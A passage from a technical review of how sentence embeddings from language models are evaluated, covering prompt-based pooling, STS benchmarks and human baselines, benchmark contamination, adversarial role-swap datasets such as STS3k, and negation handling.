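In the first row, both columns use the same model, dataset and pooling rule, but the scores differ by 14 points. Zhang and colleagues used the last layer, while Lin and colleagues used the 27th. The two groups also ran different evaluation code, and Zhang and colleagues' "prompt-free" runs still included a standard task instruction. Lin and colleagues warn that the two common evaluation pipelines give inconsistent results, so scores from different papers are hard to compare even when the method has the same name.

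### Prompting for a vector

A language model predicts the next word from its last hidden state, so a tester can write a prompt whose next word should summarise the sentence. PromptEOL puts the sentence in the template *This sentence: "…" means in one word:"* and takes the hidden state of the last token as the sentence vector. The tester only needs this vector, so the model doesn't have to generate the word.

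Adding the prompt reverses the ranking of the pooling rules. Lin and colleagues report mean scores over seven similarity datasets. Without a prompt, the last token scored 31.9 and the plain average scored 47.1. With the prompt, the last token scored 74.9 and the plain average only 51.5.

The wording of the prompt matters a lot in some models. With Mistral-7B, *Summarize sentence: "…" in one word:* scored 75.4, while *The representative word for sentence: "…" is:* scored 59.6. Such a test therefore measures the model and the prompt together. Asking for one word could also steer the vector towards the topic, because "pursuit" would be a fair summary of both "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats".

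Prompting leaves the mask in place, so earlier tokens still lack later context. One remedy is to give the model the sentence twice and average the hidden states of the second copy, whose tokens can all draw on the complete first copy. Zhang and colleagues got 71.9 on STS-B this way. Lin and colleagues' method, ReverseEOL, instead runs the model a second time with the sentence's words in reverse order and the prompt changed to "This reversed sentence". It then averages the vectors from the two runs.

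Adding the reversed vector to four existing prompts raised Llama-2-7B's average similarity score by 2.6 to 3.9 points. On ten other models, adding it to one of those prompts raised the score by 2.2 to 4.6 points. The method runs the model twice, which roughly doubles the computing time, and its results still fall short of those from dedicated embedding models.

Some of the gain from reversal comes from giving the model the same words in a second order, even a random one. With PromptEOL on Llama-2-7B, adding a vector from randomly shuffled words raised the average from 74.9 to 76.7, about half the improvement from reversed words.

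The method also has an awkward property for anyone interested in roles. Reversing "cats chase dogs" gives "dogs chase cats". With *f* for the vector from the ordinary prompt and *r* for the vector from the reversed one, the two sentences get

$$v(\text{cats chase dogs}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(\text{cats chase dogs}) + r(\text{dogs chase cats})\right]$$

$$v(\text{dogs chase cats}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[f(\text{dogs chase cats}) + r(\text{cats chase dogs})\right]$$

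If the word "reversed" in the prompt had no effect, *f* and *r* would be the same, and so would the two sentence vectors. So a higher similarity score could come with a weaker distinction between agent and patient. Lin and colleagues' benchmarks cover tasks such as similarity, retrieval and clustering, but none isolates this case.

### When a few dimensions dominate

A dimension is one position in the vector. The dot product and the lengths in the cosine formula are both calculated from sums over dimensions. A dimension whose numbers are ten times larger than the others contributes about a hundred times as much to those sums. A few such dimensions can largely determine every cosine, regardless of what the rest encode.

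In this invented example, the first number depends only on how the sentence is phrased, and the other two depend on who made the call.

| Sentence | Raw vector | Standardised vector |
|---|---|---|
| The nurse called the pilot | (10, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| The pilot got a phone call from the nurse | (2, 1, 1) | (−1, 1, 1) |
| The pilot called the nurse | (10, −1, −1) | (1, −1, −1) |
| The nurse got a phone call from the pilot | (2, −1, −1) | (−1, −1, −1) |

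With the raw vectors, the first sentence has a cosine of 0.89 with its paraphrase in the second row and 0.96 with the reversed sentence in the third. The vectors seem to fail the similarity test, although two of their three numbers are enough to identify the caller perfectly.

Standardising puts the dimensions on the same scale. The tester takes each value, subtracts that dimension's mean over a collection of sentences, and divides by the dimension's standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread. The first dimension has a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 4, so a value of 10 becomes (10 − 6)/4 = 1 and a value of 2 becomes −1. The other two dimensions already have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The first sentence's cosine is now 0.33 with its paraphrase and −0.33 with the reversed sentence.

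The means and standard deviations used to standardise the vectors should come from a large separate collection of sentences. If they come from only four sentences, adding a fifth could change every vector. Standardising also gives a dimension of pure noise the same weight as a useful one, so it can make the vectors worse. Test results for standardised vectors also don't apply to a search engine that ranks by raw cosines.

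A dimension with a large value in every sentence also makes all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. Feng and colleagues use the term anisotropy for vectors that occupy a narrow cone, where even randomly chosen words have high cosines. In their Llama models, removing the mask without contrastive training increased anisotropy in every layer. A cosine of 0.9 therefore means little without the typical cosine between unrelated sentences for comparison.

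### Mistaking the lookup table for the model

Layer numbering can cause a more basic error. In Zhang and colleagues' notation, as in much software, layer 0 holds the token vectors before any attention is applied. A tester who averages layer 0 gets the word-averaging baseline, perhaps with position vectors added, and learns almost nothing about how the model processes a sentence.

*From Tokens to Thoughts*, which compares how language models and people group concepts, illustrates the risk with single words. Its first version, from May 2025, based its conclusions about language models on rows of the input lookup table. The later version, published at the ICLR conference in 2026, reports results from both the lookup table and deeper layers. For the deeper layers, the models read each word in a sentence of the form "This is a ___."

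The difference is large. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement with human categories, the lookup rows of Llama 3 8B score between 0.02 and 0.04 on three datasets. The paper's overall figure for language models is about 0.55, well above any score it lists for a language model's lookup rows. From the rows alone, someone might conclude that Llama 3 barely represents categories such as birds or furniture.

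Another of the paper's findings held after the change. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, but in most of the models the cosines between items and their category names reflect such judgements only weakly, whether the vectors come from the lookup table or from the layer that best separates the categories. The two sources can still give different results for a particular model. For BERT-large on one dataset, the correlation with human typicality ratings was 0.38 using the lookup table and −0.12 using the deeper layer.

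### What to report

To let others repeat a test, a report must state:

- the exact model and version, and any training it had beyond word prediction
- the full text the model received, including prompts, special markers and final punctuation
- the layer, whether the count starts at 0, and whether the vector is a hidden state or something else
- how the tester chose the layer and the prompt, and on which sentences
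- the pooling rule, and whether it includes the special markers
- any standardising, and the sentences that supplied the means and standard deviations
- the similarity measure, the dataset and the evaluation code

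## Scoring a model against human similarity ratings

The most common test of sentence embeddings compares their similarity with human ratings. A semantic textual similarity (STS) dataset contains pairs of sentences that several people have rated for closeness in meaning, usually from 0 (unrelated) to 5 (equivalent). The tester averages the ratings for each pair and computes the cosine between the model's vectors for the two sentences. The Spearman correlation then measures how well the ranking of pairs by cosine agrees with the ranking by average rating, from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for the same order. Papers often multiply the correlation by 100, as with the similarity scores for BERT and Llama-2-7B above.

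Here are five pairs with invented ratings and cosines.

| Pair | Mean rating | Rank | Cosine | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse called the pilot / The pilot got a phone call from the nurse | 4.8 | 1 | 0.86 | 2 |
| A girl is playing the violin / A girl is playing an instrument | 3.8 | 2 | 0.84 | 3 |
| The nurse called the pilot / The pilot called the nurse | 2.9 | 3 | 0.97 | 1 |
| The shop is open / The shop sells eggs | 1.4 | 4 | 0.71 | 4 |
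| All the eggs broke / The pilot called the nurse | 0.1 | 5 | 0.62 | 5 |

With *d* for the difference between a pair's two ranks and *n* for the number of pairs, the formula when there are no ties is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The differences are −1, −1, 2, 0 and 0, so their squares add up to 6 and the correlation is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70.

Spearman correlation depends only on the order of the cosines. The unrelated pair's cosine of 0.62 doesn't lower the model's score because the other four pairs have higher cosines. Fodor and colleagues use this measure because some models give most pairs high cosines and others give most pairs low ones.

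The toy model's only mistake is to rank the pair with the reversed sentence first, but with only five pairs, that lowers the correlation a lot. If there were 100 pairs, and people ranked that pair 50th while the model ranked it first but kept all the others in the right order, the correlation would be 0.985. A model can therefore fail completely on a rare kind of pair and still get a very high score.

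### The datasets and the current scores

The STS Benchmark has 8,628 pairs of sentences from news headlines, image and video captions, and online forums. Fodor and colleagues list five raters per pair for the STS Benchmark and ten for SICK, which has about 10,000 pairs. SICK's raters judged relatedness, which is slightly broader than similarity (a doctor and a hospital are related but not similar). STSS-131 has 131 pairs based on dictionary definitions, and 64 raters.

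Many papers average scores over seven datasets. Lin and colleagues, for example, used the STS Benchmark, SICK, and the sets from the five annual STS competitions of 2012 to 2016. The STS Benchmark is a selection of data from such competitions, so the seven aren't independent.

Most developers now report results on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a software framework with a public leaderboard. MTEB covers more than 1,000 languages. The current English version includes nine STS datasets, according to *What Makes Decoder-Based Sentence Embeddings Strong?* (2026). STS is only one of the ten task types that *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) lists for MTEB, alongside retrieval, classification and clustering, so a model's overall rank can be a poor guide to its STS score.

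In *The Embedder's Dilemma*, El Assadi, Muennighoff and Lee (2026) compared 26 embedding models with ten large language models that rated each sentence pair's similarity without producing a vector. They used fixed subsets of ten MTEB STS tasks, so their scores aren't comparable with those on the leaderboard.

| System | Mean STS score | Mean over five task types |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 88.8 | 75.9 |
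| Octen-8B | 88.7 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 88.5 | 77.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, rating pairs directly | 88.5 | 77.6 |
| Jina-v5-Nano | 87.0 | 73.9 |
| SFR-2 | 77.9 | 73.9 |

The top scores are almost identical, and Jina-v5-Nano comes within two points of them with about 1/35 as many parameters as the 8B models. SFR-2 was the best embedding model at both classification and clustering, but it trails by about 11 points on STS. *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings* (2026) also puts the table's first three models in its leading group for English STS, along with llama-embed-nemotron-8b. One of the leaders, Octen-8B, is a further-trained version of another, Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

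### How people score on the same test

A score of 88 is hard to interpret without knowing what a person would get. In *HUME*, El Assadi, Chung and colleagues (2026) scored people and 13 embedding models on the same small samples from 16 MTEB datasets, using the same measures. The datasets covered STS, classification, clustering and the reranking of search results. Two people annotated each English dataset, and one person annotated each dataset in Arabic, Russian, Danish or Norwegian. The annotators worked independently, without seeing the original labels or the models' answers.

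For STS, the human score is the correlation between the new ratings and the dataset's original ratings. Models are scored against the same original ratings. On the four English datasets, people averaged 83.2 and the best model, Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, averaged 88.5.

| Dataset | Pairs | Human score (95% interval) | Agreement between annotators | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STS12 | 50 | 91.2 (84.9–94.9) | 0.77 | 92.0 |
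| SICK | 40 | 82.7 (69.4–90.5) | 0.63 | 94.1 |
| STS22, English | 30 | 78.4 (59.0–89.2) | 0.75 | 82.9 |
| STS Benchmark | 50 | 80.4 (67.7–88.4) | 0.58 | 90.9 |
| STS22, Arabic | 30 | 67.6 (41.7–83.3) | one annotator | 40.9 |
| STS22, Russian | 30 | 58.7 (28.8–78.2) | one annotator | 69.5 |

The last column shows the best score from any of the 13 models on each dataset, which favours the models. Even so, the best model scores above the human interval on only two datasets, SICK and the STS Benchmark, where the annotators agreed least. El Assadi and colleagues see the same pattern in other tasks and suspect that models do well in such cases by reproducing regularities in the labels rather than by understanding the text better.

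Four English datasets are too few to establish such a pattern for STS, and the agreement figures are imprecise. With 50 pairs, the 95 percent interval around 0.58 runs from about 0.36 to 0.74. HUME recommends revising or dropping datasets with agreement below 0.6, which would include the STS Benchmark, but elsewhere it gives that benchmark as an example of a reliable dataset.

The most striking result in the table is for Arabic, where one person scored 67.5 (67.6 in the table, because of rounding) and the best model scored 40.9. HUME attributes the gap to cultural and contextual knowledge that the models lack. That may be right, but the result comes from only 30 pairs and one annotator. The model's score is just below the human interval, and the same method gives the model an interval from about 6 to 67. Several of the 13 models were also built mainly for English. The gap is a good reason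 to collect more Arabic ratings, but its size is very uncertain.

The whole study had only three annotators, all of them co-authors, men aged 20 to 35, and experienced in language technology. Many of the original datasets came without detailed public instructions for raters, so the annotators may have used the scale differently from the original raters, whose scores serve as the answer key. A model trained on similar data could have learned how the original raters used the scale.

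### What it means to beat an annotator

Suppose five people rate the similarity of a pair of sentences as 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5. The average is 3.4, and a model that answers 3.4 is closer to it than any of the five people. The model needn't have understood the sentences better than they did, because each person gave their own opinion while the model was predicting the average.

A simple calculation shows how large this effect can be. Assume that each rating is a shared opinion plus a personal deviation, and that the deviations are independent and equally large for everyone. Let *r* be the correlation between two people's ratings. If *m* people average their ratings, and the answer key is the average of *k* other people's, the expected correlation between the two averages is

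$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{\left(r+\frac{1-r}{m}\right)\left(r+\frac{1-r}{k}\right)}}$$

This formula is for the ordinary (Pearson) correlation, but the Spearman correlation should be similar. With *r* = 0.6 and *k* = 5, one person scores 0.73. A predictor that matched the shared opinion exactly (infinite *m*) would score 0.94. It couldn't reach 1 because the average of five people still contains some of their personal deviations. A model that scores between 0.73 and 0.94 predicts the average opinion better than a typical person does.

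The formula fits HUME's results quite well, assuming the two annotators' ratings are treated as an average. It predicts human scores of 91 for STS12, 85 for SICK and 80 for the STS Benchmark, and the actual scores were 91.2, 82.7 and 80.4. The human scores may therefore mainly reflect how much people's ratings differ. By the same formula, about 13 people would have to pool their ratings to match the best model's 90.9 on the STS Benchmark. The model is impressive at predicting human opinion, but pooling people's ratings adds no insight into a sentence beyond what those people already had.

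The formula covers only random disagreement, which lowers the highest possible score. Systematic errors in the answer key are worse, because a model gains points by reproducing them. In the Russian part of STS22, a dataset of news articles, El Assadi and colleagues found pairs rated 4, the top score, even though one text contained much more information than the other. In their example, one text reports that a company announced its earnings, and the other also gives the amount and the reasons. The annotator rated such pairs 2 or 3, which seems more reasonable than 4 but lowers the human score. Some texts also contained page numbers and advertisements left over from web pages.

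English datasets have problems too. Some sentences are hard to interpret without context, and Fodor and colleagues quote a headline, "5 nations meet on haze", and a forum sentence, "You should prime it first". In a sample of 50 sentences from one forum source, 13 were fragments or had pronouns with nothing to refer to. The captions, by contrast, are too simple. Of 6,500 caption sentences, 3,218 have "is" as their only verb, as in "A dog is barking", so they barely test how a model handles sentence structure.

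### Training on the benchmark

Many benchmark datasets come with training examples from the same source as the test examples. A model trained on these learns what kinds of sentences to expect and how the raters scored them, even if it never sees a test pair. Its score is then weaker evidence of how it would handle other text.

Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how the leaderboard tries to make this visible. It gives each model a zero-shot score

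$$z = 1 - \frac{n_{\text{train}}}{n_{\text{total}}}$$

where *n*<sub>total</sub> is the number of datasets in the benchmark and *n*<sub>train</sub> is the number whose training data the model has used. A model that trained on two of 40 datasets would get 0.95. On the older English version of MTEB, Chung and colleagues found that the highest-ranking models owed their positions to training on benchmark tasks, and that models with lower scores might do better on unfamiliar data.

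The leaderboard at first showed only models with a perfect zero-shot score or with unknown training data. Users objected that this punished developers for being honest, since a model whose developer disclosed nothing stayed on the list. The maintainers then switched to showing the zero-shot score next to the results. The score is still a coarse measure because it depends on what developers disclose, treats training on one example from a dataset the same as training on all of them, and ignores artificial training data written to resemble the benchmark.

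Changing the test sentences is a more direct check. In *PTEB*, Frank and Afli (2025) used the language model Gemma 3 27B to paraphrase the benchmark's sentences at the time of testing, so no embedding model could have trained on those exact wordings. They scored the models against the original human ratings and repeated the test with six sets of paraphrases. The average score over nine English STS datasets fell for all five embedding models, by between 1.7 and 5.1 points. Qwen3-Embedding-8B fell from 84.9 to 79.9. Its smaller versions lost similar amounts, so the larger model was not more robust.

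The results varied a lot between datasets. Scores on STS12 fell by 10.5 points on average, while those on STS22 rose by 0.5.

At least two things besides inflation from training on the benchmark could explain part of the drop. Paraphrasing both sentences can remove words they shared, which would hurt a model that relies on shared vocabulary even if it had never seen the benchmark. The paraphrases may also have changed the meaning, in which case the old ratings no longer quite apply. Other language models judged the paraphrases to be close but not identical to the originals, with average ratings from 4.2 to 4.7 out of 5.

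Frank and Afli (2026), in *The Harder Text Embedding Benchmark (HTEB)*, checked the second explanation by asking people to rate STS Benchmark pairs before and after paraphrasing. The average rating fell only from 2.36 to 2.28 on the 0-to-5 scale, and 88 percent of ratings stayed within one point. But the ratings of individual pairs moved up or down by an average of 0.65 points. Some of that is probably ordinary inconsistency between ratings, but changes of this size would reduce the score of even a perfect model. The drops in PTEB are real, but they have several causes and don't measure the effect of any single one.

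HTEB adds other changes, such as summarising, expanding and translating the text, and covers many tasks besides STS. On English datasets, 11 models lost 8.4 points on average, or 4.6 without the translations. In three families of embedding models, the loss stayed at around five points for most sizes.

### How much of the score is shared vocabulary?

The main weakness of these datasets is that a method can do well on them without using word order. Fodor and colleagues averaged fixed word vectors, after removing very common words such as "the", and compared the result with several neural networks, including InferSent, a 2017 network that reads a sentence's words in order, and an older version of OpenAI's commercial embeddings.

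| Method | STS Benchmark (test set) | SICK | STSS-131 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.689 | 0.597 | 0.871 |
| InferSent | 0.661 | 0.663 | 0.868 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.835 | 0.805 | 0.960 |

The word average reaches 83 percent of the OpenAI score on the STS Benchmark and 91 percent on STSS-131. It also scores slightly higher than InferSent on both datasets, even though InferSent, unlike the average, takes word order into account and so could distinguish "cats chase dogs" from "dogs chase cats".

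The word average does well because sentences about the same thing tend to share words, and because few datasets of naturally occurring sentences contain many pairs like "the nurse called the pilot" and "the pilot called the nurse". Fodor and colleagues conclude that the human ratings in existing datasets mainly reflect word similarity. The raters may have considered sentence structure too, but the datasets contain few pairs where it would have changed their ratings.

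The table also doesn't show that the OpenAI embeddings get most of their score from vocabulary, because two methods can produce similar rankings for different reasons. A tester can estimate what a model adds with a partial correlation, which measures its agreement with people after removing what the baseline already predicts. If ρ<sub>mh</sub> is the correlation between model and humans, ρ<sub>bh</sub> between baseline and humans, and ρ<sub>mb</sub> between model and baseline, then

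$$\rho_{mh \cdot b} = \frac{\rho_{mh} - \rho_{mb}\,\rho_{bh}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{mb}^2)(1-\rho_{bh}^2)}}$$

For the STS Benchmark, ρ<sub>mh</sub> is 0.835 and ρ<sub>bh</sub> is 0.689. If ρ<sub>mb</sub> were 0.8, the partial correlation would be about 0.65, so the embeddings would add a good deal. That improvement could come from capturing sentence structure, but it could also come from representing word meanings better, such as by distinguishing the senses of "bank", or from giving more weight to the important words.

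*SAGE* (Goel, Lee and Ramchandran, 2025) compared five commercial embedding models with simple measures of text overlap. Instead of STS pairs, it uses mostly longer documents, some of which a program has altered by fixed rules. One of the simple measures, Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words that two texts share divided by the number that appear in either. In one test, the program inserted irrelevant text or deleted passages, and a model or measure scored well if its similarity values fell in proportion to the amount of change. Jaccard similarity scored 0.905, and the best embedding model scored 0.794.

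This result is less damaging than it sounds. Counting words should pass the test almost automatically, because each inserted or deleted passage changes the word count. Embeddings did better than simple measures on a test that compared similarity scores with people's opinions of summaries, which is closer to STS. The best embedding model scored 0.682 and the best simple measure 0.591.

SAGE's robustness test checks more directly whether a similarity measure captures meaning. The test used altered copies of each document, some with superficial changes, such as typos or synonyms, and others with changes in meaning, such as added negations. A measure passed on a document if it rated the superficially changed copy as most similar to the original, a summary as next, and the copy with the changed meaning as least similar. The best embedding model passed on 32 percent of documents, and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small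 on only 1 percent. A measure based on counting edited characters passed on 33 percent.

The required order is open to dispute, though. A long report with one sentence negated keeps most of its original content, so a reader could reasonably call it more similar to the original than a short summary is. This objection is weaker for single short sentences, since swapping two nouns can change the whole event while keeping the same words. Fodor and colleagues therefore wrote their own dataset, STS3k, in which many pairs share their words but differ in meaning.

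## Sentence pairs that share words but differ in meaning

A test that gives no credit for matching words needs sentence pairs whose word overlap does not predict how similar they are in meaning. The table compares "The nurse called the pilot" with four rewrites of it, using Jaccard similarity to measure word overlap.

| Change | New sentence | Word overlap | Same event? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | The pilot called the nurse | 1.00 | no |
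| Negation | The nurse never called the pilot | 0.80 | no |
| Added modifiers | The tired nurse called the young pilot from the clinic at noon | 0.40 | yes |
| Paraphrase | The pilot got a phone call from the nurse | 0.33 | yes |

The two sentences with the most overlap are the ones that change the event, so a method that counts words gets the order backwards.

If a pair is made by swapping two nouns, both participants should be able to play either role. Swapping the nouns in "The chef chopped the onion" gives an absurd sentence, which a model could tell from the original by its oddness alone. Adding "never" changes a sentence's length as well as its meaning, so a control such as "The nurse just called the pilot" shows how far any extra word moves the vector.

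### STS3k

Fodor and colleagues wrote 2,800 sentence pairs for STS3k. Each sentence is a single clause with a subject, a verb, an object and sometimes details such as time or place. They left out pronouns, proper names and explicit negation, which they considered especially hard to encode in vectors.

In the 1,735 adversarial pairs, word overlap is a misleading guide to meaning. Of these, 914 swap two, three or four sentence elements. One swap of four elements turns "The firm paid for the project with the new government" into "The new government projected increased pay for the firm". Another 679 pairs add one to six modifiers to one of the sentences. The last 142 are split equally between paraphrases and pairs that describe opposite situations without a word like "not". The 1,065 non-adversarial pairs are more like those in older datasets.

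Of 523 people recruited online, 501 passed the attention checks. Each rated 110 pairs from 1 to 7, which gave about 20 ratings per pair. The reliability of the average ratings, estimated by comparing one half of the raters with the other, was 0.953 overall and 0.940 for the adversarial pairs. A perfect predictor of the shared opinion would therefore score about 0.97 on the adversarial pairs (the square root of 0.940), so noisy ratings can't explain low scores.

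| Method | Ordinary pairs | Adversarial pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Average of word vectors | 0.800 | −0.291 |
| InferSent | 0.830 | −0.088 |
| Sentence-BERT (a later version) | 0.866 | 0.145 |
| OpenAI embeddings | 0.890 | 0.184 |
| ERNIE, final layer | 0.834 | 0.227 |
| DefSent | 0.868 | 0.494 |
| AMR-CN (hybrid) | 0.631 | 0.608 |
| VerbNet-CN (hybrid) | 0.652 | 0.647 |

ERNIE is a general-purpose transformer similar to BERT. DefSent is a transformer trained to match dictionary definitions to the words they define. Fodor and colleagues suspect that this training explains its lead over the other transformers, but they don't know why it would help.

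The two hybrids introduced in the paper use fixed word vectors, but compare them role by role instead of averaging the whole sentence. VerbNet-CN labels the verb and seven roles, such as agent, patient and location. It averages the word vectors within each role, computes the cosine between matching roles in the two sentences, and takes a weighted average of these cosines. The verb has a weight of 3, the agent, patient and theme (roughly, the thing that is moved or discussed) have 2 each, and the other four roles have 0.5 each.

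With the toy vectors used earlier, "cats" and "dogs" have a cosine of 0.8, and so do "chase" and "pursue". Compared with "cats chase dogs", the reversed sentence and the near-paraphrase "cats pursue dogs" get

$$\text{reversed: } \frac{3(1)+2(0.8)+2(0.8)}{7} \approx 0.89 \qquad \text{near-paraphrase: } \frac{3(0.8)+2(1)+2(1)}{7} \approx 0.91$$

The near-paraphrase now comes out closer. With summed word vectors, the reversed sentence had a cosine of 1 and the near-paraphrase 0.97.

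Human ratings also fell steadily as more elements changed. On a scale where pairs with added modifiers average 1, people gave about 0.6 to pairs with one altered element and 0.4 to pairs with four. The cosine similarities from Sentence-BERT and OpenAI's embeddings changed much less.

### Training on STS3k

Fodor and colleagues then trained small neural networks to predict the ratings from both sentences' embeddings, reducing each embedding to eight numbers to match the hybrid's eight role scores. When they split the pairs at random into training and test sets, the transformers' embeddings scored 0.2 to 0.3 with the smallest networks and 0.7 to 0.8 with the largest. VerbNet-CN scored about 0.7 with networks of any size. When the networks were trained only on ordinary pairs and tested on adversarial ones, none of the transformers' embeddings did well, while VerbNet-CN stayed around 0.6. Results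 were similar with the full embeddings.

They also retrained the whole of Sentence-BERT. These are the approximate correlations on adversarial pairs:

| Training data | Sentence-BERT | VerbNet-CN |
|---|---|---|
| None from STS3k | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Random sample of all pairs | 0.8 to 0.85 | 0.8 to 0.85 |
| Ordinary pairs only | 0.4 | 0.57 |

They conclude that the transformers' sentence representations do not readily support generalisation to new kinds of sentences. The last row is evidence against the claim that Sentence-BERT's measure of similarity carries over to unfamiliar pairs. But averaged word vectors score 0.80 on the ordinary pairs, so a network trained on those pairs can do well by learning little beyond word overlap. Its failure on swaps may be due more to the training examples than to information missing from the embeddings.

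### What the adversarial score measures

The word average gets a negative score because of how Fodor and colleagues chose the pairs. Swaps have high word overlap and mostly low ratings, while pairs with added modifiers have lower overlap and mostly high ratings. A model's score therefore depends heavily on whether it ranks modifier pairs above swaps.

The score can depend more on how a model ranks the two types of pair against each other than on how it orders pairs within each type. Suppose, as a simplified case, that half the pairs are swaps, half have added modifiers, and people rate every modifier pair above every swap. A model that ordered the pairs perfectly within each half but gave every swap a higher cosine than every modifier pair would score −0.5. A model that ranked every modifier pair above every swap but ordered the pairs within each half at random would score about 0.75.

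Sentence length alone could produce the 0.75, because the two sentences differ in length in modifier pairs but usually not in swaps. The real ratings overlap, so the effect would be smaller in STS3k. Still, a network trained on a random sample of all the pairs could learn this shortcut, so high scores after such training are hard to interpret. A low score is also ambiguous, because the cosine may barely reflect roles or may fall too much when a sentence gains detail. In Fodor and colleagues' breakdown by pair type, swapping elements had little effect on most transformers' cosines, which suggests that the first problem is real.

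The hybrid used automatic role labels that had been corrected by hand, a benefit no embedding model had. These corrections explain little of its advantage, because its adversarial score fell only from 0.647 to 0.627 when GPT-4 labeled the roles instead. The hybrid also benefited from taking its main weights from human ratings of similar, simpler sentences, and from STS3k's single-clause sentences, which suit a method based on a short list of roles. Its results are good evidence that people's ratings depend on roles, but it isn't a better general-purpose embedding, since it did worse than the plain word average on ordinary pairs.

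The transformers' vectors may still contain the role information. The low correlations show only that sentence structure has too little effect on the cosine, or the wrong kind. ERNIE's input layer scored −0.206 on the adversarial pairs and its final layer 0.227, so the layers in between did improve the cosines. The final layer even scored higher than OpenAI's embeddings on these pairs, although it scored far lower on the STS Benchmark (0.549 against 0.835). Perhaps training for similarity makes a model emphasise topic at the expense of structure, but the two models differ in too many ways to be sure.

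### Newer models and role swaps

All the transformers in the STS3k study date from 2023 or earlier, and there seems to be no published rerun with the embedding models of 2025 and 2026. Tests on similar pairs have continued, though. Mahajan, Bansal and colleagues (2024) ran an early one, *ALIGN-SIM*, which checked 13 models against five criteria, and no model met all five. One criterion required a sentence to be closer to its paraphrase than to a version with some words swapped at random. Models built for sentence embedding mostly failed when only one pair of words was swapped, while some large language models, especially Llama 2, did better. But random swaps usually produce ungrammatical sentences, so the large language models may have been responding to bad grammar rather than to the change in meaning.

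The closest recent counterpart to STS3k's swaps is *ALEE*, by Michail, Psychias and colleagues (2026). They tested 14 embedding models with fewer than 600 million parameters, including EmbeddingGemma (2025) and two Jina v5 models (2026). A parser turned an English sentence into a graph of its meaning, a program changed one thing in the graph, and a generator turned the result back into English. The program could swap agent and patient, add a negation, substitute an antonym, or replace a word with a more general one, such as "penguin" with "bird".

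The embedding model then had to place a translation of the original sentence closer to the original than to the altered version. Guessing would succeed half the time. The translations covered more than 275 languages.

No model was right every time. Negation was the easiest change to detect, and the other three were harder, all to about the same degree. Larger models based on text generators did no better than smaller encoders. In one of the three datasets, accuracy was 16 percent lower on paragraphs than on single sentences, even though only one sentence in each paragraph had changed.

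With this design, unlike STS3k, word overlap doesn't automatically favour the wrong answer, because the translation usually shares few words with either English sentence. But only the altered sentence has been through a parser and a generator. In one example from Michail and colleagues, the original describes tidal forces between a galaxy's dark matter and the Milky Way's. In the role-swapped version, a tide "looks at" effects and the Milky Way has disappeared. A model could reject that sentence without any information about roles. Regenerating the original from its unaltered graph would make the comparison fairer.

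### Negation

Negation was the easiest change in *ALEE*, yet other studies find that embeddings handle it badly. In *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, Cao (2025) used a program to negate the first sentence in pairs from the STS Benchmark. One was "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", which people had rated as almost equivalent to another headline about the same finding. Eight of nine embedding models gave the original sentence a higher cosine with its negation than with that headline, and the ninth gave a tie. With gte-large, the cosine was 0.86 for the paraphrase and 0.95 for the negation.

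Across ten models, a sentence was closer to its negation than to the other sentence in its pair in about 23 percent of pairs that people had rated 4 to 5, and in about 52 percent of those rated 3 to 4. Cao concludes that the models treat a sentence and its negation as roughly similar in meaning. However, no one rated the negated pairs, and a 3 on the STS scale means that two sentences are "roughly equivalent" but differ in important information. Some people might give "the horse is white" and "the horse is not white" a 3.

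The two studies' results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. In *ALEE*, the correct sentence matches the translation in full, so adding "not" has to move the vector only slightly in the right direction. In Cao's test, the paraphrase uses different wording, which also lowers its cosine, so the negation has to lower the cosine by more than the rewording does, which it often fails to do.

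If the vectors record negation but give it too little weight, changing the weights should help. Cao tried this without retraining the models. For each dimension *k*, he calculated how much it added to a sentence's cosine with a paraphrase, minus how much it added to the cosine with the negation. He averaged the result over many examples and rescaled it to get *v<sub>k</sub>*. The weight is then

$$w_k = \frac{e^{a v_k}}{\sum_j e^{a v_j}}$$

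where a larger *a* puts more emphasis on the dimensions that tell negation from paraphrase. This improved the models' results on negation tasks significantly. The weights are the same for every sentence, so they can't tell the model which sentences are negated. That information must already have been in the vectors. Cao recommends the new weights only for tasks where negation matters, because in a search by topic a negated sentence may be just as relevant.

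Models that place text and images in a shared space show a similar pattern. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) subtracted the vector for each concept from the vector for "not" plus that concept. The differences were about 31 percent as long as an embedding and had an average cosine of 0.62 across concepts, so "not" had a fairly consistent effect. Ranking images by this difference alone placed an image without the concept above one with it 70 percent of the time (chance is 50 percent). The paper concludes that the text vectors encode negation and that the failure comes from how the similarity score uses them.

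Failure to capture negation matters to anyone who relies on similarity scores. In *The Sound of Absence* (2026), models that match text to audio still favoured recordings that contained a sound when the query asked for its absence. According to *Interpretable Text Embeddings and Text Similarity Explanation* (2025), most retrieval models did no better than chance when ranking documents that differed only by negation. Further training is a possible remedy. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) used sets of three contrasting texts written by a large language model, and found that variety in the training data mattered more than quantity.

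### "Only", combined sentences and figurative language

Japanese allows an unusually clean test of whether a model's sentence embeddings reflect meaning or just shared words. *Taro-shika ko-nakatta* means "only Taro came", but the particle *shika* ("only") requires a negative verb. The sentence therefore differs by one particle from *Taro-wa ko-nakatta*, "Taro did not come", which contradicts it. *Taro-dake ki-ta* also means "only Taro came", but has an affirmative verb.

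*Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (Mikami and Yanaka, 2026) compared 328 such triples in five language models, using a Japanese version of the one-word prompt described earlier. In every model, the average cosine was higher with the contradictory sentence than with the equivalent one. The gap ranged from 0.003 in LLM-jp-4-8B to 0.028 in Swallow-3.1-8B. These gaps are small, nearly all the cosines were above 0.9, and the averages don't show how many triples each model got wrong.

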